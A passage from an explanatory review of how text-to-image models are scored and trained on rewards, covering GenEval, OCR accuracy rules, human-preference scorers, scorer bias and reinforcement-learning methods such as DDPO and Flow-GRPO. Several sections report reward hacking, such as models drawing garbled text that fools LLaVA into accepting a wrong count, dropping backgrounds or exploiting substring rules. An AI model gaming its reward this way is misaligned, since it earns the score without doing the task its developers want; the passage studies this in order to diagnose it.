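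The last of these complicates the example of the three mugs, because a flat picture that looks like clip art passes only if the detector still recognises the mugs. The detector therefore sets some lower limit on how crude a picture can be, but that limit depends on what Mask2Former can recognise, not on what a person would accept as a photograph.

The fixed list of 80 objects is another limit. GenEval can count the people in a picture but not the fingers on their hands.

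### OCR accuracy

Liu and colleagues tested written text with prompts such as: a sign that says "OPEN". GPT-4o wrote 1,000 prompts for the test and another 20,000 for training. After the image model draws the sign, OCR software reads it, and the score is

accuracy = max(1 − N_e / N_ref, 0).

N_ref is the number of characters in the target text. N_e is the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the text in the image into the target.

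Suppose the target is "METROPOLIS" and the OCR system outputs "METR0POLS". One edit changes the zero to an O and another inserts the missing I. The target has ten characters, so the accuracy is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8.

OCR accuracy gives partial credit for misspelled signs, so Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's average of 0.59 in Liu and colleagues' tests doesn't mean that 59% of its signs were right. If every sign had ten letters and one of them was wrong, the average would be 0.9 even though no sign was spelled correctly. The score also depends on the OCR software, since a correct sign in ornate lettering loses points if the software misreads it.

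### Extra words and the substring rule

Liu and colleagues' formula heavily penalizes extra text, even if the prompt didn't rule out other words. If a poster reads "METROPOLIS" with "CITY TOURS" underneath, removing the nine extra letters takes nine edits, and the accuracy falls to 0.1.

Scoring code often handles this with a substring rule, which gives the image full marks if the target appears anywhere in the text the OCR reader found. Pref-Restoration's *ocr.py*, which is in a folder named after Flow-GRPO and appears to be a copy of its scorer, uses this rule, although the formula in the Flow-GRPO paper doesn't mention it. The program ignores spaces and capitalization, joins all the text in the image into one string, and looks for the target in it. If the target isn't there, the program uses the edit distance, capped at the target's length. A comment in the code describes the cap as a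 one-character penalty for unrelated text, but an image that reaches the cap scores 0.

ByteDance's *Source code for verl_omni.utils.reward_score.genrm_ocr* (2026) uses nearly the same rule but has a vision-language model read the text. The model's output is somewhat random under the default settings, so the same image could get different scores on different readings. The model might also correct misspellings when transcribing the text, which would make the score too high.

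In *Mage-Flow* (2026), Microsoft's Mage Team instead splits the text at line breaks and punctuation and compares the target with each segment. If no segment contains the target, the score is based on the closest segment. When a prompt has several targets, the score is the average over them. The program in Pref-Restoration's file checks only the first piece of quoted text in the prompt.

MMOCR, a general toolkit for testing text readers, divides the edit distance by the length of the longer string, so extra text lowers the score but rarely reduces it to zero. A word-level measure is stricter about spelling because it counts only words that are entirely correct.

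The table shows the scores these rules give three posters whose target text is "METROPOLIS". All scores ignore spaces and capitals, and the scores for MMOCR's measure are 1 minus the distance.

| Rule | "METR0POLS" | "METROPOLIS" above "CITY TOURS" | "METR0POLS" above "CITY TOURS" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published formula alone | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Substring rule, all text joined | 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 |
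| Substring rule, best segment | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Distance divided by the longer string | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| Share of target words entirely correct | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The four rules based on edit distance agree when the image contains only the target text, but their scores can differ by as much as 0.9 when it also contains other text. The choice of rule therefore matters more for posters and book covers than for plain signs.

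Substring rules can also give credit by accident. A sign reading "TOP ENTRY" contains "open" once the spaces are removed, so it would get full marks for a prompt that asked for "OPEN". A sign that repeated "OPEN" six times would also get full marks.

In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) measure OCR accuracy differently, as the share of the target's characters that the OCR system recognises. They report a score of 0.0002 for the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, while Liu and colleagues report 0.59. Liang and colleagues switched off classifier-free guidance, which probably explains most of the gap. Comparing OCR accuracies from two papers therefore requires checking the prompts, the OCR system, the scoring rule and the guidance setting.

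### Partial credit for training

GenEval's pass or fail works well enough for a test, but it can be a poor signal for training. In the method that Liu and colleagues use, each image's effect on the update depends on how its reward compares with those of the other images in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If every image in the group fails, they all get 0 and the model learns nothing from comparing them. This happens often on hard prompts. If a model gets a prompt right 5% of the time and makes ten images per group, about 60% of the groups (0.95¹⁰) will contain no correct image.

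Liu and colleagues therefore soften the rules. For counting, the reward is

r = 1 − |N_gen − N_ref| / N_ref,

where N_gen is the number of objects in the image and N_ref is the number in the prompt. If the prompt asks for four giraffes and the model draws five, the image fails the benchmark but earns 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 as a reward. Seven giraffes earn only 0.25, so the model can learn that five is better than seven before it ever draws four. The formula as printed has no lower limit, and nine giraffes would earn −0.25. For position and colour, an image earns part of the reward for the right number of objects and the rest if their position or colour is also right.

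A softened reward can rank two models differently from the benchmark it is based on. If a prompt asks for four giraffes, a model that always draws five earns an average reward of 0.75 but scores 0 on the benchmark. A model that draws four half the time and seven the other half earns only 0.625 but scores 0.5. A training run could in principle get stuck at always drawing five. This doesn't seem to have happened to Liu and colleagues, whose model went from 0.50 to 0.95 on the strict counting test.

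Partial credit isn't strictly necessary for learning to count, either. Liang and colleagues kept GenEval's all-or-nothing rule as their reward, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score still rose from 0.20 to 0.98 with their method and to 0.96 with a group-based method like Liu and colleagues'. But they generated 3,840 images per training round for this reward, ten times as many as for preference scores, because small batches made some of the older methods unstable. DDPO, one of those methods, failed on GenEval even with the larger batches. Partial credit seems useful mainly for getting enough information from fewer images.

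OCR accuracy already gives credit for each correct character, so Liu and colleagues use the same formula as both the reward and the test.

### What the rules leave free

Every GenEval prompt begins with "a photo of", but no rule checks that the image looks like a photograph. Annotators in the 2023 study rated the realism of each object from 1 to 3, but the GenEval score doesn't include any measure of realism. There are also no rules for background, lighting or style. Objects can be any size as long as the detector can find them, and outside the counting task, an image can contain more than the minimum number of objects.

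OCR accuracy ignores even more of the image than GenEval does. The example prompt in Pref-Restoration's file is for the New York skyline with "Hello World" written in fireworks. The scorer checks only for "Hello World", so those words in black on a white page would get full marks without a skyline or fireworks. The text's size, typeface and position affect the score only if they affect whether the software can read it.

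These gaps do limited harm when comparing ordinary models, which usually draw a background and plausible lighting even when these aren't checked. During training, however, features that the rules ignore can still change the chance of passing. Overlapping giraffes may merge into one box, and each giraffe needs a confidence of 0.9 to count, so a row of large, well-separated giraffes on a plain background is more likely to earn the reward than a herd under trees. Large, plain letters are also safer than small or ornate ones. The rules don't require empty backgrounds or huge text, but experiments in 2026 did produce oversized text and flat images.

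When Liang and colleagues trained on GenEval alone, the objects were often correct, but the model simplified the backgrounds or dropped them altogether, sometimes very early in training. They show example images but don't give a count, so it isn't clear how common the problem was. Liu and colleagues measured a similar decline when they trained on OCR accuracy without a KL penalty. The DeQA score for image quality fell from 4.07 to 3.66. With the penalty it was 4.06, and OCR accuracy was nearly the same in both runs (0.93 and 0.92). The model could therefore learn to render text correctly without making worse images, but the OCR reward alone didn't penalize lower image quality.

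*Mage-Flow* uses a different safeguard in training, mixing prompts for images that contain text with prompts whose images a vision-language model grades for looks or for how well they match the prompt. This is partly to stop the model from specialising too much in text. Because each prompt gets only one kind of grade, a sign with perfect spelling and ugly lighting still gets full marks. The safeguard works only if what the model learns about lighting from the other prompts carries over to signs.

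## Scorers trained on human choices between images, 2023–2025

GenEval and OCR accuracy don't measure lighting or style because it is hard to write rules for judging either. Preference scorers learn from examples instead. Researchers show people two images made for the same prompt, record which one they choose, and train a neural network to predict the choice.

### How choices become a score

A choice only shows which of two images someone liked better, but a metric has to give every image a number. The Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, connects the two. It assumes that each image has a score r, and that the chance of a person choosing one image over another depends only on the gap between their scores. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, write the standard form as

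P(person chooses image 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))).

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If image 1 leads by 1, the chance is 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%. A lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

During training, the network scores both images, and the formula turns the gap into a probability. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

loss = −log P(the choice the person made).

If the chosen image scored 1 point higher than the other, the loss is 0.31. If it scored 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31, and the update raises its score relative to the other's much more strongly. Pairs that the network already predicts correctly with high confidence barely change it.

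The loss depends only on score differences between images for the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score for one prompt would not change it. A score of 0 therefore has no special meaning, and comparing average scores between models is fair only if every model gets the same prompts.

A small gap between scores can also represent a larger preference than it seems to. PickScore and HPSv2 are based on the cosine similarity between CLIP embeddings of the prompt and the image. Training multiplies this similarity by a large scale factor, but papers often report HPSv2 without it. If the factor is about 100, CLIP's upper limit, a reported gap of 0.01 corresponds to a predicted 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring image. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's lead of 0.008 over SDXL on HPSv2.1 would then correspond to a chance of about 69% for a single pair of images.

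### ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2

*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used prompts that people had written for Stable Diffusion, with four to nine images per prompt. Hired annotators rated each image for prompt fit, fidelity (whether objects look right) and harmlessness, then ranked the images for each prompt. The scorer is built on BLIP, which feeds image features into the text network as it processes the prompt, whereas CLIP encodes image and text separately and compares them only at the end, by cosine similarity. Trained on the same rankings, BLIP predicted 65.1% of held-out choices and CLIP 63.0%.

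*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected choices from people who wanted the images for themselves. Users of a web app typed a prompt, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one. PickScore is a version of CLIP trained on these choices, with a target probability of 50% for each image in a tie.

Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) hired 50 annotators and 7 people to check their work for *Human Preference Score v2* (HPSv2). They included images from other generators and real photographs to get more variety than Stable Diffusion alone could give. They also had ChatGPT strip style words from user prompts, since about 15% of the prompts in their source named the same artist, Greg Rutkowski. The full dataset has 798,090 comparisons. The 645,090 training comparisons come from only 107,515 rankings, because each training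 annotator ranked four images at a time and each ranking yields six comparisons.

| | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Hired annotators | 4,375 users of a web app | Hired annotators |
| Source of training images | Stable Diffusion | Stable Diffusion 2.1, early SDXL, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, DALL·E 2, CogView2, photographs |
| Comparisons | 136,892 (including test pairs) | 583,747 | 645,090 |
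| Backbone | BLIP | CLIP ViT-H/14 | CLIP ViT-H/14 |
| Accuracy on its own test | 65.1% | 70.5% | 83.3% |
| Human accuracy or agreement | 65.3% | 68.0% | 78.1% |

The accuracies in the table come from different tests, so they don't show that HPSv2 is 18 points better than ImageReward. On ImageReward's test, HPSv2 gets 65.7%, almost the same as ImageReward. HPSv2's own test is easier because it often pairs a good model with a weak one. Annotators agreed with each other 93.1% of the time when comparing images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the much weaker GLIDE, and HPSv2 matched people's choices 98.8% of the time. For Stable Diffusion 1.4 against 2.0, those figures were 65.2% and 72.0%.

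Kirstain et al. call PickScore's accuracy superhuman, but the humans it beat were the researchers' friends and colleagues, who had to guess what a stranger wanted from a short prompt. The test had only 500 examples, so PickScore's 2.5-point lead over humans could be partly luck. Random guessing scores 56.8% on the test, not 50%, because ties earn half a point.

A scorer that is right on about 65% of pairs can still be accurate enough to rank models, since its errors partly cancel out over many images. Xu and colleagues ranked six models by hand on 100 prompts, and ImageReward put them in the same order. CLIPScore put their fourth-ranked model first.

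### HPSv3 and UnifiedReward

By 2025, the images in these datasets were much worse than what new models could make. HPSv3 added images from newer models such as FLUX.1-dev, along with high-quality photographs as an upper reference point. The new dataset has 1.17 million comparisons. Some are choices made by users of the image generator Midjourney, and 9 to 19 people judged each of the other pairs. Ma and colleagues trained only on the pairs where almost all of these annotators agreed. This removes many bad labels, but also many of the close comparisons that matter when judging two good models.

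The table shows how often each scorer matches people's choices on four test sets, in percent.

| Scorer | HPSv3 | HPSv2 | Pick-a-Pic | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 76.9 | 85.4 | 72.8 | 66.8 |
| PickScore | 65.6 | 79.8 | 70.5 | 61.6 |
| HPSv2 | 65.3 | 83.3 | 63.8 | 65.7 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 59.9 | 76.8 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| ImageReward | 58.6 | 74.0 | 61.1 | 65.1 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 48.6 | 65.1 | 60.8 | 57.1 |

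The older scorers get 66% or less on the newer images, and plain CLIP does slightly worse than chance. HPSv3 has an advantage in the first column because it was trained on the same kind of data, but it also leads in the other three, though by only about a point on ImageReward's test.

HPSv3 differs from HPSv2 in its data, loss and backbone. The backbone, a vision-language model called Qwen2-VL-7B, seems to matter most. When Ma and colleagues trained CLIP under the same conditions, it scored only 63.5% on the new test, less than the older PickScore, while a smaller Qwen2-VL scored 66.3%. More and better data evidently did little without a backbone that could use it.

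The new loss treats each score as a normal distribution and averages the Bradley–Terry probability over both images' distributions, so the network can represent uncertainty about a hard pair. It added 2.2 points on Pick-a-Pic but only 0.6 on the new test.

*Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2025) introduces UnifiedReward, a vision-language model trained to write its verdict as text instead of using the Bradley–Terry formula. The verdict is either a score for one image or a statement that one image is better than another. About 236,000 training examples cover four tasks: judging generated images, generated videos, answers to questions about images, and answers to questions about videos. Some examples also have labels for whether each element of the prompt appears in the image. These labels distinguish a missing object from a flaw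 such as bad lighting, which a choice between two images can't do on its own.

UnifiedReward matched 70.9% of the human choices in GenAI-Bench, a separate dataset, with ties left out. HPSv2 matched 68.4%, PickScore 67.2% and ImageReward 65.0%. A version of UnifiedReward trained only on judging generated images got 64.0%, and longer training raised this only to 65.0%, so training on other tasks as well helped. Switching to a stronger base model, Qwen2.5-VL, helped even more, with the same training reaching 76.0% at 7 billion parameters and 79.0% at 32 billion.

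A follow-up, *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), has the model write out its reasoning about several aspects of an image before judging it. This makes it easier to see why an image lost, although the written reasons may not match what determined the score.

### DeQA and technical quality

DeQA doesn't use the prompt or compare two images. It rates technical quality, such as whether a picture is blurred or overexposed. You, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Regress Accurate Image Quality Scores*, trained a vision-language model to complete the sentence "The quality of this image is" with bad, poor, fair, good or excellent. These words count as 1 to 5, and the score is their average weighted by the model's probabilities:

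DeQA = 1·p(bad) + 2·p(poor) + 3·p(fair) + 4·p(good) + 5·p(excellent).

If the model gives "fair" 10%, "good" 60% and "excellent" 30%, the score is 4.2.

The training labels come from datasets in which many people rated each image. An earlier method, Q-Align, divided the scale from 1 to 5 into five equal bands, one for each word, and kept only the word whose band contained the average rating. The border between "fair" and "good" was at 3.4, so an image rated 3.38 became "fair" and one rated 3.49 became "good", although people saw almost no difference between them. DeQA's labels instead spread the probability over all five words to match how much the raters disagreed. On one dataset, this cut the average rounding error in the labels from 0.302 to 0.008. *Revisiting MLLM Based Image Quality Assessment* (2025) points out that some error would remain even if the model predicted the labels perfectly,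 because the method assumes that ratings follow a normal distribution.

DeQA is useful for catching a loss of image quality, such as the fall from about "good" to slightly below "fair" when Liu and colleagues trained on GenEval without a KL penalty. But it can't replace a preference scorer, because it doesn't check whether the image matches the prompt. A sharp, well-exposed picture of two mugs gets the same score even if the prompt asked for three.

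### Prompt fit, looks and defects in one number

A person comparing two images has to weigh how well each fits the prompt, how good it looks and whether anything is malformed, and then give a single answer. The scorer learns only from that answer, so its score mixes all three.

The instructions to annotators partly determine how much prompt fit counts toward a score relative to other qualities. Xu and colleagues told annotators that fidelity and harmlessness usually matter more than prompt fit, unless one image fits the prompt clearly better and is only slightly worse otherwise. Wu and colleagues told annotators to rank a more attractive and realistic image first even if the other fits the prompt better, and to let prompt fit decide when the two look about equally good. In one of their examples, where the prompt asks for a cat with two horns, a clean picture of a cat with elf ears ranks above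 a blurry, distorted picture.

Users of the Pick-a-Pic app chose between images for their own reasons, but Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often selects a more attractive image than CLIP does, sometimes one that follows the prompt less closely.

If the missing mug lowers an image's score by 0.5 and the soft morning light raises it by 1.5, the image leads by 1, and the formula gives it a 73% chance of winning. A scorer can therefore penalize a wrong count and still rank the image first. If annotators would have chosen the same image, the scorer has predicted their choice correctly, but its score is a poor measure of counting.

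The results on HPSv2's test suggest that looks can explain many of the human choices. The aesthetic predictor, which doesn't use the prompt, matches 76.8% of them, more than ImageReward and 6.5 points less than HPSv2. This evidence is indirect, since a better model may produce images that are both more attractive and closer to their prompts. Looks don't dominate on Pick-a-Pic, where the aesthetic predictor did no better than random guessing.

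The evidence on counting is more direct. Su and colleagues found that all three 2023 scorers performed close to chance on one of their counting tests. In *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo on each of the same three scorers and then ran GenEval.

| Trained on | Its own score, before and after | GenEval counting | GenEval attribute binding | GenEval overall |
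|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| ImageReward | 0.955 → 1.056 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| HPSv2 | 0.277 → 0.282 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| PickScore | 22.03 → 22.72 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.66 |

All three scores rose, but counting didn't improve with any of them, even though nearly a third of the counting images had been wrong. If PickScore's values here are on its training scale, its rise of 0.69 corresponds to about a 66% chance of winning a comparison. The model got worse at putting the right colour on the right object even as its PickScore rose. Most of the other differences are small enough to be noise.

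Spelling probably has even less influence on the scores, though this is inferred from HPSv2's design and training data rather than measured. HPSv2 shrinks every image to 224 by 224 pixels and divides it into patches 14 pixels wide. In an image 1,024 pixels wide, a letter 40 pixels tall shrinks to about 9 pixels, which is smaller than one patch. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that their prompts overlook logos and graphic design, where lettering matters most. Large letters should stay more legible, and HPSv3 works at a higher resolution of 448 pixels.

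A scorer can also miss defects that its annotators penalised. The annotators who ranked images for ImageReward marked about 21% of the images as having malformed or missing body parts, but the network may not have learned to recognise some of these defects, such as extra fingers.

Finally, the single number averages over people as well as qualities. The Bradley–Terry model has only one score per image, so it treats differences in taste as random noise. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) instead fits a separate reward to each of 631 Pick-a-Pic users and tests it on 50 of that user's held-out choices. Separate rewards are useful for generating images for one person, but benchmark designers still have to decide whose preferences to average.

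### Do the scorers penalise detail?

Ba and colleagues argue that scorers built on CLIP and BLIP give unfairly low marks to richly detailed images. Their explanation treats the information in an image as the sum of what it shares with the prompt and what it adds:

I(image) = I(shared) + I(added).

They then approximate CLIPScore as

CLIPScore ≈ I(shared) / √(I(prompt) × I(image)).

A short prompt can't describe every detail of an image. Once an image shows everything in the prompt, more detail raises I(image) but not I(shared), so the score falls. For example, if the prompt and the shared part both hold 4 units of information, an image with nothing extra gets 4/√(4 × 4) = 1. Adding 5 units of detail lowers the score to 4/√(4 × 9) = 0.67.

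The formula is more an analogy than a derivation, because CLIP's cosine isn't a ratio of information. But its prediction is testable, and the researchers built a dataset, Pick-High, to test it. They took 360,000 Pick-a-Pic prompts, had a language model add detail to each one, and generated an image from each expanded prompt with a recent text-to-image model. Each prompt then had three images: the one a user rejected, the one the user preferred, and the new one. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each scorer ranked in the same order as the dataset.

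| Scorer | User's preferred image above the rejected one | Detailed image above the preferred one |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.3 | 52.8 |
| ImageReward | 64.6 | 58.0 |
| HPSv2 | 67.0 | 71.6 |
| PickScore | 74.8 | 75.4 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 50.9 | 77.8 |
| ICT | 64.7 | 100 |

The criticism fits CLIP and ImageReward better than PickScore and HPSv2, which usually gave the detailed image the higher score. For the second column, the researchers labelled the detailed image as best because of how they had made it, not because people chose it, so a scorer that ranks it lower isn't necessarily wrong.

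Comparing scores within one model rules out differences between generators. With expanded prompts, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo's CLIPScore fell from 0.340 to 0.326 and its ImageReward score from 0.955 to 0.914, while its aesthetic score rose from 6.56 to 6.78. PickScore fell by only 0.02, which is practically a tie under the Bradley–Terry formula. Some of the fall in CLIPScore may reflect a worse match to the user's request, if the added details drew attention away from what the user had asked for.

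The proposed remedy is the ICT score, short for "image-contained-text". It measures how much of the prompt appears in the image and is meant to ignore anything extra. For ordinary images, the training target is

target = min(CLIPScore / θ, 1),

so once CLIPScore reaches the threshold θ, a higher value earns nothing more. The rejected image's target also can't exceed the preferred one's. The detailed images always get a target of 1. A second network, called HP, then ranks images by looks without using the prompt, and multiplying the two gives a combined score called ICT-HP. This is a sensible way to stop one network from having to learn prompt fit and looks together.

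ICT's perfect result in the second column mostly shows that it learned the labels it was trained on. It may just recognise the style of the newer generators. It matched 64.7% of the choices people made, ten percentage points less than PickScore.

The human study is better evidence for the remedy. Ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts, judging both how well they expressed the prompt and how good they looked. The model trained on ICT-HP beat the original 67.3% of the time and a version trained on PickScore 71.4% of the time. A model trained on ICT alone beat the original only 56.2% of the time, while one trained on HP alone beat it 70.9% of the time. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from HP, the network that ignores the prompt.

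### Higher scores for dominant demographic features

Preference scorers can also reward features unrelated to the prompt or the quality of the image. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues tested this in two ways in *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026).

The first experiment left the image model unchanged and adjusted its starting noise step by step to raise a score. It began with noise that produced a person of a known race and gender from a neutral prompt, such as "a photo of a doctor", and used a classifier to check who appeared after the adjustment. With HPSv2 as the score, 89.2% of the images that initially showed non-White people ended up showing someone the classifier labelled White. The figure was 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. Images of White people almost always stayed White under HPSv2 and ImageReward.

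The noise adjustment itself could have caused some of this, so the researchers also ran it with a score that rewards only fine detail and uses no training data. With this control, 10.4% of the images of Black people became White, compared with 86.1% under HPSv2 and 80.5% under ImageReward. PickScore, at 8.0%, was no worse than the control.

In tests whose prompts specified race and gender, raising PickScore increased the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual. The share rose by about 19 percentage points for images of women and 7 for images of men, even though the prompts described ordinary scenes, such as someone holding a cellphone.

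The second test, which involved no optimisation, estimated how much a person's race and gender changed an image's score, using sets of images that differed mainly in those features. HPSv2 and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest on average and images of Asian people lowest. This held even for prompts with negative words such as "dishonest", so the scorers weren't simply associating White people with good qualities.

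Gender affected scores most when the prompt named an occupation. Images tended to score higher when the person's gender matched the majority in that job, according to official US employment data. The pattern wasn't symmetrical, because images of men also scored higher for many jobs where women are the majority. The effect was weaker when the image showed a uniform or a workplace, possibly because the scorer relies more on the person's appearance when little else connects the image with the job.

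The gap between HPSv2 and the control is too large to dismiss easily, but the exact percentages are less certain. The race classifier uses CLIP, which may itself be biased, and the first test covers only one way of optimising an image. In the second test, the matched images sometimes also differed in earrings, facial hair or background. Xu's experiment with altered skin tones showed that such side effects can easily be mistaken for a demographic preference.

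The study also can't determine whether the bias comes from the annotators, the generated images they compared or the captions used to train CLIP and BLIP. If the bias is already in the backbone, recruiting more varied annotators would do little about it. Abdel Magid and colleagues call for better data and training methods but don't test any. Using HPSv2 to check a model trained on ImageReward wouldn't reveal the problem, since both scores reward the same shift.

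## Training a model to raise one score, 2023–2025

Researchers designed most of the scores described so far to grade or select images. In 2023, several groups began training image models to raise such scores. The simplest way is to generate many images, score them, and train the model further on its own output, giving more weight to the images that scored well. Kimin Lee and colleagues did a single round of this in early 2023. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* introduced DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization), which used a more exact form of reinforcement learning, and Flow-GRPO later built on the same idea.

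### Treating each denoising step as a decision

Reinforcement learning makes well-rewarded outputs more probable, so it needs to know how probable each output was. Computing this for a finished image from a diffusion model is impractical. DDPO gets around the problem by treating every denoising step as a separate decision. At each step, the network predicts an average for the slightly cleaner image, and the sampler adds a little random noise. The next image x_{t−1} is therefore a draw from a normal distribution, and its probability is easy to compute. The update follows the average, over many images, of

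reward × Σ_t ∇ log p(x_{t−1} | x_t, prompt),

where ∇ log p is the change to the network's weights that would make that step more probable. A high reward makes every step on the way to the image more likely, including steps that contributed nothing. The reward can come from any program that returns a number.

The experiments trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on several rewards, one at a time. The model's pictures changed from naturalistic images to artistic drawings when the reward was the LAION aesthetic predictor's score and the prompts were the names of 45 common animals. When the reward was a small file size, the model removed backgrounds and smoothed the rest of the image. It eventually produced noise with no recognisable content when rewarded for a large file size.

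Another reward measured how well an image matched its prompt. LLaVA, a vision-language model, described the image, and the reward was higher the more of the prompt's meaning the description contained. The original model never succeeded with "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on that prompt alone would probably have taught it nothing. Its results on that prompt improved because it also trained on easier ones. Nearly all the images became more cartoon-like, although the reward did not specify a style. The paper suggests that most existing pictures of animals doing human activities may be cartoons, or that LLaVA may recognise simple drawings more easily. If the second explanation is right, the model was partly learning to make images that LLaVA could recognise easily.

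The counting experiment, in which the model wrote a garbled "six turtles" above eight turtles, went worse. The paper calls this a typographic attack, where writing in a picture misleads the network that interprets it. The bad spelling suggests that the model had learned to draw marks that LLaVA accepted in place of the right number of animals, but not to write the phrase.

DDPO had no built-in safeguard against images getting worse while the reward kept rising. The researchers looked through saved versions of each model and picked the last one before the images began to deteriorate. That was reasonable for a demonstration, but it requires a person to check the images.

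An appendix contains an early out-of-domain check. The researchers trained on ImageReward with four prompts and also tracked the aesthetic score. For "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score had started to fall by the time ImageReward had scored 25,000 images. It had no comparable drop for the other three prompts, so the decline depended on the prompt as well as the reward.

### Passing gradients through the scorer

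DDPO learns slowly because it gets only one number per image. If the scorer is a neural network, it is also possible to calculate how a small change to each pixel would change the score. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) presents a method called DRaFT that does this, and *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) presents a similar one called AlignProp. Both trace the score back to the pixels, then through the denoising steps to the image model's weights.

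Done naively, this would take about a terabyte of GPU memory. Both teams reduced this by recomputing intermediate results when needed and training only a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Clark and colleagues raised the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO did. Prabhudesai and colleagues needed 48 minutes to reach an HPSv2 score that took DDPO about 23 hours.

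The table shows their results on prompts they hadn't used in training. They appear to report HPSv2 values multiplied by ten, so the table divides those values by ten.

| Model | Aesthetic score, new animals | HPSv2, new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5.64 | 0.286 |
| DDPO | 6.82 | 0.293 |
| AlignProp | 8.71 | 0.332 |

An average aesthetic score of 8.71 is hard to trust. LAION found that only about one web image in 3,800 scored 6.5 or higher, so the predictor was probably trained on few images it would rate as high as 8.71, and its scores at that level are mostly extrapolation.

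Prabhudesai and colleagues asked people to compare images from models trained on HPSv2 with the original model's, collecting 500 responses to each question. People preferred AlignProp's images 79.2% of the time for quality and 65.6% of the time for their match with the prompt. If HPSv2's scale factor is about 100, a rise of 0.046 in the score predicts that people would choose the new image 99% of the time. The comparison is rough, because HPSv2 combines quality and prompt match, and the study may have used a different mix of prompts. Still, the images seem to have improved much less than the score suggests. This is a mild form of reward overfitting, and it would be easy to miss because people did prefer the new images.

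Clark and colleagues found a similar pattern. Training Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2 raised its HPSv2 score from 0.270 to 0.354, far above the 0.277 of an early version of SDXL. Training it on PickScore instead raised its HPSv2 score only to 0.287, about a fifth of that gain. The two scorers share a CLIP backbone, so more of the gain might be expected to carry over from one to the other. Some of the extra gain from training on HPSv2 may still be real improvement by the standards of HPSv2's annotators, but the 0.354 score is not enough to conclude that the small 2022 model had overtaken SDXL.

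Some side effects were visible in the images. Models trained on preference scorers added detail even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. In a brief test with plain CLIP similarity as the reward, the score rose but the images got worse after many steps. This fits the earlier suspicion that CLIP guidance in GLIDE produced images that scored well because of quirks in the scorer.

Both teams also saw the images lose their variety. When Prabhudesai and colleagues traced the score through all 50 denoising steps, the model produced the same image for every prompt within two epochs (passes through the training prompts). They got better results by tracing it through a random number of steps, from 0 to 50. Clark and colleagues found that tracing through only the last step gave the best results for the computing time, but training on the aesthetic score still produced very similar high-scoring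 images. The images became alike even when they randomly disabled up to 95% of the scorer's units. Adding a reward for differences between images made them more varied but overly stylised, and lowered the aesthetic score.

They had more success against overfitting to one scorer. They trained on HPSv2, used PickScore as an out-of-domain check, and compared early stopping, a KL penalty, and shrinking the LoRA weights after training, which moves the model part of the way back to the original. Shrinking the weights worked best. It also lets a developer try many strengths after a single training run, while each strength of the KL penalty needs its own run.

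These methods only work if the score changes smoothly with the pixels. An object detector's confidence does, and Clark and colleagues used one to increase the number of strawberries in a fruit bowl. GenEval's final count and OCR accuracy's edit distance change in whole steps, so a tiny change to the image usually leaves both the same. Training on them requires a method like DDPO, which uses only the score's value.

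### Adding randomness to a deterministic sampler

Flow-GRPO (Liu et al., 2025) brought reinforcement learning of this kind to flow models by adapting GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method for training language models. In *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, Liu, He and Li (2026) count more than 200 papers in the line of work that followed.

A flow model's usual sampler is deterministic, so the same starting noise always gives the same picture. This causes two problems for reinforcement learning. The update requires the probability of each step, which takes a lot of computation for a deterministic process. The sampler also can't produce different continuations of the same half-finished image, which limits exploration.

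Simply adding noise at every step would leave the finished image noisy. Flow-GRPO therefore removes a matching amount of the noise already there. For a step of length h, the update is

x_{t−h} = x_t − h·v − h·(σ²/2t)·n + σ·√h·ε.

The first two terms on the right are the ordinary step, where v is the direction the network predicts. The third removes some of n, the model's estimate of the noise in the image, which equals x_t + (1 − t)·v. The last adds random noise ε. Liu and colleagues prove that, for very small steps, the removal and addition balance exactly, so the images have the same distribution at every noise level as under the deterministic sampler. Each step is now a draw from a normal distribution, as in DDPO.

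The amount of added noise is σ = a·√(t/(1 − t)), where a is an adjustable scale factor. With a at 0.1, the model explored too little and the reward rose slowly. Raising a to 0.7 sped up training, and 1.0 gave no further benefit. Much higher values degraded the images so badly that they received no reward, and training failed.

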